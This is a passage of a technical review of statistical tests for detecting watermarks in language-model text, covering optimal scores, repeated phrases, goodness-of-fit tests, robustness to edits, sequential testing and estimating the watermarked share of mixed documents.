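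This can happen when the model's top token probability is higher than the verifier assumed. If it is 0.99, the distance exceeds 0.9 with probability 0.8% under the limit formula, nearly as often as in unwatermarked text. About 30% of the next-token distributions that Li and colleagues recorded from ChatGPT-3.5-turbo had a top probability above 0.99. In a 299-token text with that share of near-certain tokens, these tokens alone would prevent detection about half the time at Δ = 0.1.

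Editing has the same effect. A replaced token is independent of U, so its distance exceeds 0.9 with probability 1%. If the hash function uses the previous five tokens, the replacement also changes the numbers for the next five. One replaced token then affects six distances, and the probability that at least one of them exceeds 0.9 and prevents detection is about 6%. For ten replacements spaced well apart, the probability is about 45%.

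A smaller Δ makes a veto less likely, but it also weakens the evidence that the score can draw from each token.

### Truncation and simulated thresholds

Theorem 4.2 states that the efficiency rate of a truncated version of h*, cut off at −M and M, goes to infinity as M grows. It does not cover h* itself. Li and colleagues describe the truncation as a technical device for the proof, which needs a score that is bounded and never infinitely steep. The general theorem on efficiency rates also requires the score to have a finite mean in unwatermarked text, but the mean of h* is minus infinity.

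Truncation would matter in practice too, because a large distance would then subtract M from the sum instead of ending the test. At Δ = 0.1, the proof's lower bound on the rate is about 0.019 + 0.01M for all but small M. Raising M improves this bound but makes the test more fragile. With M = 5, one distance above 0.9 cancels the amount that about 220 watermarked tokens add to the sum on average.

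The infinite mean also rules out the usual threshold formula, so Li and colleagues simulate the threshold for h*. They draw n distances from the unwatermarked distribution, add up their scores and repeat this 500 times. They take the 1 − α quantile of the 500 sums as an estimate of the threshold, then average ten such estimates.

Simulation can also fail to give a usable threshold. At Δ = 0.1 and α = 5%, more than 95% of unwatermarked texts of 299 tokens or longer have a sum of minus infinity, so the exact threshold is minus infinity. Every text reaches that threshold, so the rule as written would flag them all. The verifier can avoid this by truncating the score or by flagging only texts with a finite sum. Li and colleagues do not mention infinite sums when they describe the simulation.

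Repeated phrases add another complication because they reuse the same U and shuffle. When two different tokens are chosen in the same context, their numbers are still independent under Gumbel-max, but their distances under the inverse-transform watermark are dependent because they share one U. Cai and colleagues derive the joint limiting distribution of such distances and score each group by its log-likelihood ratio. As before, their optimality theorem gives an infinite rate, but only through truncated scores.

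### A weaker result than for Gumbel-max

The inverse-transform theorem holds only in a limit, and it covers a narrower class of distributions than the Gumbel-max theorem, leaving out many ordinary next-token distributions. The Gumbel-max theorem identifies one best score for any vocabulary size and every Δ-regular distribution.

One of the excluded distributions is (0.9, 0.1), the least-favourable distribution for Gumbel-max at Δ = 0.1. In a large vocabulary where only two tokens are possible, with these probabilities, a watermarked distance exceeds 0.9 with probability (2/3)Δ³, or about 0.0007. The test that requires every distance to stay below 0.9 would miss about 18% of such texts at 299 tokens and about 86% at 3,000, since each extra token is another chance for a distance to exceed 0.9.

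A different pivot gives a guarantee without the limit. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, use the same kind of decoder to hide a message of several bits, reversing the shuffled order when a bit is 1. With R for the chosen token's normalised rank, their pivot is the product

X = (2U − 1)(2R − 1).

X averages zero in unwatermarked text. In watermarked text, when the message bit is 0, X averages c(1 − ΣP_w²), where c is a constant close to 1/3. This formula holds for every next-token distribution and any vocabulary size, so there is no need to average over shuffles by hand.

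For a Δ-regular distribution, the average of X is at least about (2/3)Δ(1 − Δ). Zhang and colleagues look for the best score against every distribution of X between −1 and 1 whose average is at least that large. That score is −log(1 − qx), where q is a number below 1 that depends on Δ and the vocabulary size. At Δ = 0.1 in a large vocabulary, q is about 0.5, so the score stays between about −0.4 and 0.7 and no single token can prevent detection.

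The guaranteed rate in that case is about 0.016, compared with 0.0288 for the optimal Gumbel-max score over the same Δ-regular class. The 0.016 figure is conservative, because the worst case may be a distribution of X that no next-token distribution can produce. For small Δ the rate is close to 2Δ², so the text length needed for detection still grows as 1/Δ², compared with 1/Δ for the optimal Gumbel-max score.

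## How the rules perform on simulated text, model output and mixed documents

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested their rules on simulated text and on the output of two small language models. The simulation used a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a false-positive rate of 5% and 5,000 texts at each length.

The test for false positives used unwatermarked texts in which every token was drawn at random. Nearly all the rules flagged between 4% and 6% of these texts. The rule that counts pivots of at least 1/e came close to 5% only on texts longer than 300 tokens, probably because a count takes only whole values, so its threshold can't be set to give exactly 5%.

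In the simulated watermarked text, one token had probability 1 − Δ_t at each step, with Δ_t drawn uniformly between 0.001 and 0.5, and the other 999 tokens split the rest equally. The optimal Gumbel-max score missed the fewest texts, followed by Aaronson's score, log r and the counting rule. For the inverse-transform watermark, the optimal score beat the original −r. The ranking stayed the same when the upper limit for Δ_t was 0.1, 0.3 or 0.7.

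When the top token has 999 alternatives, each with a very small probability, the Gumbel-max watermark is much easier to detect than in the score's worst case, a choice between two tokens. For the inverse-transform watermark, the simulation design matches the special case that the theory covers, so the result gives little information about ordinary next-token distributions.

The language models, OPT-1.3B and Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, continued news articles from C4, a large collection of web text. Each error rate came from 500 texts. False positive rates again mostly stayed between 4% and 6%, especially beyond 100 tokens, and the scores ranked in the same order as before. Li and colleagues measured these rates on unwatermarked output from the same models rather than on human writing, which in theory makes no difference.

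The new scores seem to have a modest advantage over existing rules. Li and colleagues describe them in the abstract as "competitive" and sometimes more powerful, and in the appendix as comparable on Sheared-LLaMA.

Both models ran at a temperature of 0.1. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens, so a 60–40 choice between two tokens at temperature 1 becomes roughly 98–2 at 0.1. The watermark signal is therefore weak, and the text tends to be repetitive.

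### Choosing Δ

A larger Δ gives a higher guaranteed rate, but fewer next-token distributions are Δ-regular. Of the 4,997 distributions that Li and colleagues recorded from ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, 88.65% were 0.0001-regular, 81.36% were 0.001-regular and 70.28% were 0.01-regular.

They suggest multiplying the share of distributions that satisfy each Δ by the efficiency rate at that Δ, then choosing the Δ with the largest product. For the optimal Gumbel-max score, the rate at Δ = 0.01 is about 0.0019, which gives a product of 0.0013. At Δ = 0.178, which about 43% of the distributions satisfy, the rate is about 0.067 and the product is 0.029, more than twenty times as large. On their data, the best Δ was moderately below 0.5, which was the largest value they considered.

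This method rests on Proposition 2.1, so the product can overstate how fast misses shrink. The data also came from answers to twenty open-ended questions at temperature 1, so they do not describe the much sharper distributions in the model experiments. Later experiments used quite different values of Δ. Cai and colleagues used 0.05 for Gumbel-max and 0.1 for inverse-transform when they ran the 2024 rules on OPT-1.3B, while *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* tuned Δ to 0.2 and 0.5.

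### Repeated phrases

Because the hash function usually reads only the last few tokens, repeated phrases often break the assumption that the pseudorandom numbers are independent. If the same token follows the same context again, the pivot has exactly the same value as before. Human writing also contains such repeats, and Cai and colleagues cite the shout "All's well! All's well!" in *Moby-Dick*.

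Repeated pivots raise the false-positive rate because a sum test counts each repeat as new evidence. Suppose an unwatermarked text of 400 tokens contains 200 different pivots, each appearing twice. The sum then has twice the variance used to set the threshold, so a test designed for 5% false positives flags about 12% of such texts.

Cai and colleagues divide the text into "minimal units", the smallest groups of pivots that are independent of one another. For Gumbel-max, a unit contains all the places where the same context led to the same token, so it has only one distinct pivot. For the inverse-transform watermark, a unit contains every place with the same context, whichever token followed. The verifier gives each unit a single score and adds up the scores.

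The best score for a repeated Gumbel-max pivot depends on Δ. Above a certain threshold, it is the same h* as for a single token. Below a lower threshold, for a unit of k places, it is

kΔ / ((k − 1)(1 − Δ)) · log y,

where y is the shared pivot and k is no larger than the vocabulary. Between the two thresholds, no score pairs with a least-favourable distribution in the way that h* pairs with P*.

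The logarithm appears because repetition is evidence that a token is likely. The score h* gives extra weight to pivots very close to 1, which tend to come from rare tokens, but a rare token is seldom selected twice in the same context. In the worst case for k = 2, the likely token has probability 1 − Δ both times, while the remaining Δ goes to a different token each time. Only the likely token can then be repeated, so the extra weight near 1 disappears.

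For exactly two places, this score fails the paper's test of optimality. The test requires (1 + 3a)/(1 + 3a − 4a³) to be at most 1, where a = Δ/(1 − Δ), but the ratio is above 1 for every positive Δ, though only slightly when Δ is small.

The theorem supports the common practice of dropping repeated pivots and running an ordinary test on the rest. In a simulation where 15% to 20% of the data were repeats, Cai and colleagues found that existing rules had a false-positive rate of about 3% when the target was 1%. Dropping the repeats lowered the rate to about 1%, and misses stayed about the same or fell slightly. On 2,000 human-written texts from C4, false-positive rates after this step ranged from 0.6% to 1.4%.

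These results make the 2024 false-positive rates surprising. Li and colleagues excluded repeats by assuming that the hash function reads all the preceding text, but their experiments used windows of five tokens in the simulation and four for the language models. With a four-token window and text generated at temperature 0.1, one would expect repeats to raise the false-positive rate well above 5%.

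Cai and colleagues also tried giving each unit its own Δ, based on the highest top probability within it. When they took these probabilities from the model that wrote the text, misses fell substantially. A verifier normally lacks these probabilities, so the researchers also estimated them by running the finished text through OPT-1.3B without the original prompt. Even these rough estimates beat the earlier rules. But OPT-1.3B had also written the text, so a verifier using a different model might gain less.

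### Tests that use the whole distribution

A sum test reduces the pivots to one total, while a goodness-of-fit test compares their whole distribution with the known distribution for unwatermarked text. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The chi-squared test sorts the pivots into bins and compares each count with its expected value.

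*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* evaluates eight goodness-of-fit tests on the Gumbel-max and inverse-transform watermarks and Google's SynthID. The text was generated with OPT-1.3B, OPT-13B and Llama 3.1-8B at four temperatures, using 1,000 prompts from C4 and 1,000 from ELI5, a set of questions that call for long answers. For comparison, the paper reports the best result from the applicable sum tests, including the least-favourable score of Li and colleagues. It prints that score without the logarithm, so it is unclear whether the experiments used exactly the 2024 rule.

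The table gives the percentage of watermarked C4 texts that each test missed at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over the three models.

| Watermark | Temperature | Tokens | Best sum test | Anderson–Darling | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.3 | 200 | 18.5 | 15.5 | 18.5 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.3 | 400 | 15.1 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.7 | 200 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.7 | 400 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
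| Inverse-transform | 0.3 | 200 | 38.7 | 33.6 | 21.8 |
| Inverse-transform | 0.3 | 400 | 27.1 | 9.3 | 3.6 |
| Inverse-transform | 0.7 | 200 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Inverse-transform | 0.7 | 400 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At temperature 0.7, doubling the length did not help the sum tests, although in theory the miss rate should fall exponentially with length. The same was roughly true on ELI5 with Gumbel-max, where the best sum test missed 7.0% of texts at 200 tokens and 7.4% at 400. This is probably because some texts loop. In an extreme case at temperature 0.1, Llama answered a question about television screens with an endless string of "1;1;1". Once a model loops, each further token is almost certain, so the Δ-regularity assumption fails.

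Repetition also explains much of the goodness-of-fit tests' advantage at low temperatures. Copied pivots create steps in the distribution, which these tests detect. Removing the copies made these tests perform slightly worse, roughly level with the sum tests.

This is also a weakness, because unwatermarked text can be repetitive too. One human-written basketball report in C4 uses the phrase "during the second half" 15 times, and the researchers warn that such text could trigger a false alarm. Cai and colleagues argue that any gain from repetition brings uncontrolled false positives. The problem did not appear in a test on 1,000 human-written texts, where the false-positive rates were between 0.4% and 1.5%. Unwatermarked model output at the same low temperature would be a harder test, because it is far more repetitive than human writing.

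The researchers expect heavy repetition to become rare as models improve, so the gains at temperature 0.7 may matter more in future. These gains persisted at a much stricter false-positive rate of one in 100,000. At that rate, with Gumbel-max and 400 tokens, the chi-squared test missed 0.4% of texts, compared with 1.1% for the best sum test.

None of this contradicts the optimality of h*, which concerns independent pivots in the worst case.

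### Edited text

When someone edits a watermarked text, some pivots return to their unwatermarked distribution. In *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, Li, Ruan, Wang, Long and Su treat such a text as a mixture of watermarked and unwatermarked pivots and propose Tr-GoF, a goodness-of-fit test for Gumbel-max.

The version in the 2025 comparison has a simple form. For each cutoff r, let F(r) be the share of pivots above 1 − r. In unwatermarked text this share should be about r. The test statistic is the largest value of

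(F(r) − r)² / (2r(1 − r))

among cutoffs where F(r) exceeds r, leaving out extremely small cutoffs. Dividing by r(1 − r) adjusts for chance variation, so a modest excess of pivots very close to 1 can count as much as a larger excess elsewhere. This suits edited text, in which a few strongly marked tokens may survive among many that carry no signal.

In the experiments in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, Tr-GoF had little or no advantage over the best sum test when the edits were light. At temperature 1, after random deletion of 20% of the words, Tr-GoF missed 0.4% of Gumbel-max texts and the best sum test missed 0.5%. Both missed 0.5% after 20% of the words were replaced with synonyms. Tr-GoF did much worse on the inverse-transform watermark, missing 10.3% of texts after 20% deletion, compared with 1.6% for the best sum test.

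These figures include only the best sum test in each case, so they would not show whether the optimal inverse-transform score fails on edited text. In theory, replacing a single word can stop that score from detecting the watermark.

The differences were larger when the editor knew the key and targeted the strongest evidence. The simulation replaced the highest 50% of pivots with fresh draws from the unwatermarked distribution. The best sum test then missed 38.0% of Gumbel-max texts and 34.6% of inverse-transform texts. Kuiper's test, which adds the largest gap above the expected distribution to the largest gap below it, missed 14.6% and 0.4%, respectively. Removing the highest values brings the sum closer to that of unwatermarked text but leaves the distribution with an unusual shape, which Kuiper's test can detect. The simulation changed the pivots directly, whereas replacing a real word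 would also change the pseudorandom numbers for the next few tokens.

### Text checked as it arrives

The tests so far assume that the verifier checks a text once, at a length fixed in advance. A verifier who checked after every token and stopped at the first positive result would get many more false positives, since each check is another chance for error.

The e-process tests of Su and colleagues avoid this problem. The verifier starts with 1 and multiplies it by a non-negative factor for each token. In unwatermarked text, each factor averages at most 1, whatever came before. The verifier declares a watermark if the product reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-positive rate. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens in unwatermarked text is at most α, however long the text is.

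The score h* already supplies a suitable factor, e^(h*(r)). At Δ = 0.1, this factor is r^(1/9) + r^9, which averages 1 when r is uniform. If every next-token distribution is (0.9, 0.1), the log of the product grows by about 0.031 per token, so it reaches log 20 after roughly 100 tokens.

Su and colleagues instead learn the factors from the text seen so far, so the verifier does not have to choose Δ. They report that their tests are competitive with existing ones and sometimes beat methods that allow only a single check.

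### Mixed documents

Many documents combine human and model writing, and a reader may want to know what share of the text carries the watermark. Chai and Wang (2026), in *Sample Complexities of Estimating Gumbel–Max Watermark Proportions*, study how many tokens it takes to estimate this share. They assume that every next-token distribution is Δ-regular but otherwise unknown.

The first estimator uses only the pivots. It applies a polynomial to −log Y for each pivot Y and averages the results. The polynomial is chosen to average 1 for an unwatermarked token and close to 0 for a watermarked one, whatever the next-token distribution, so the overall average is close to the share of unwatermarked tokens. A polynomial of higher degree brings the watermarked average closer to 0 but makes the estimate noisier.

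The hard part is that predictable watermarked tokens have pivots that look almost unwatermarked. For N tokens, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to

N^(−(2/π)·arctan √Δ).

At Δ = 0.1 the exponent is about −0.195, so halving the error takes about 35 times as many tokens. At Δ = 0.01 it takes more than 50,000 times as many. In most statistical problems, four times as much data is enough to halve the error. Chai and Wang also prove that every estimator based on the pivots alone has a similarly slow rate when Δ is small, although their bounds do not determine the exact exponent.

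An earlier estimator of the watermarked share achieved the usual rate, but it needed extra samples of fully watermarked text with similar next-token distributions. Such samples are rarely available.

The pivot discards much of the evidence. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a token and its full set of pseudorandom numbers carry 0.325 units of information about the watermark, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while the pivot carries only about 0.031. A verifier would need to know the probabilities to use all of the larger amount, but Chai and Wang show that the full data can help with estimation even when the probabilities are unknown. Their second estimator uses each token and all its numbers, and the number of tokens needed for an error of τ grows as

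(1/τ)² · (1/Δ)^(|W| − 1),

where |W| is the vocabulary size. Halving the error now takes only four times as many tokens, and a matching lower bound shows that this dependence on τ and Δ is the best possible for a fixed vocabulary.

The second factor grows rapidly with vocabulary size. At Δ = 0.1, it is 10 for a vocabulary of two tokens and 10^31,999 for a realistic one of 32,000. The advantage of the full data is therefore proven only for a fixed vocabulary and very long samples, not for ordinary-length documents from a real model. The proof also concerns estimating the watermarked share, which is harder than detecting whether a watermark is present.
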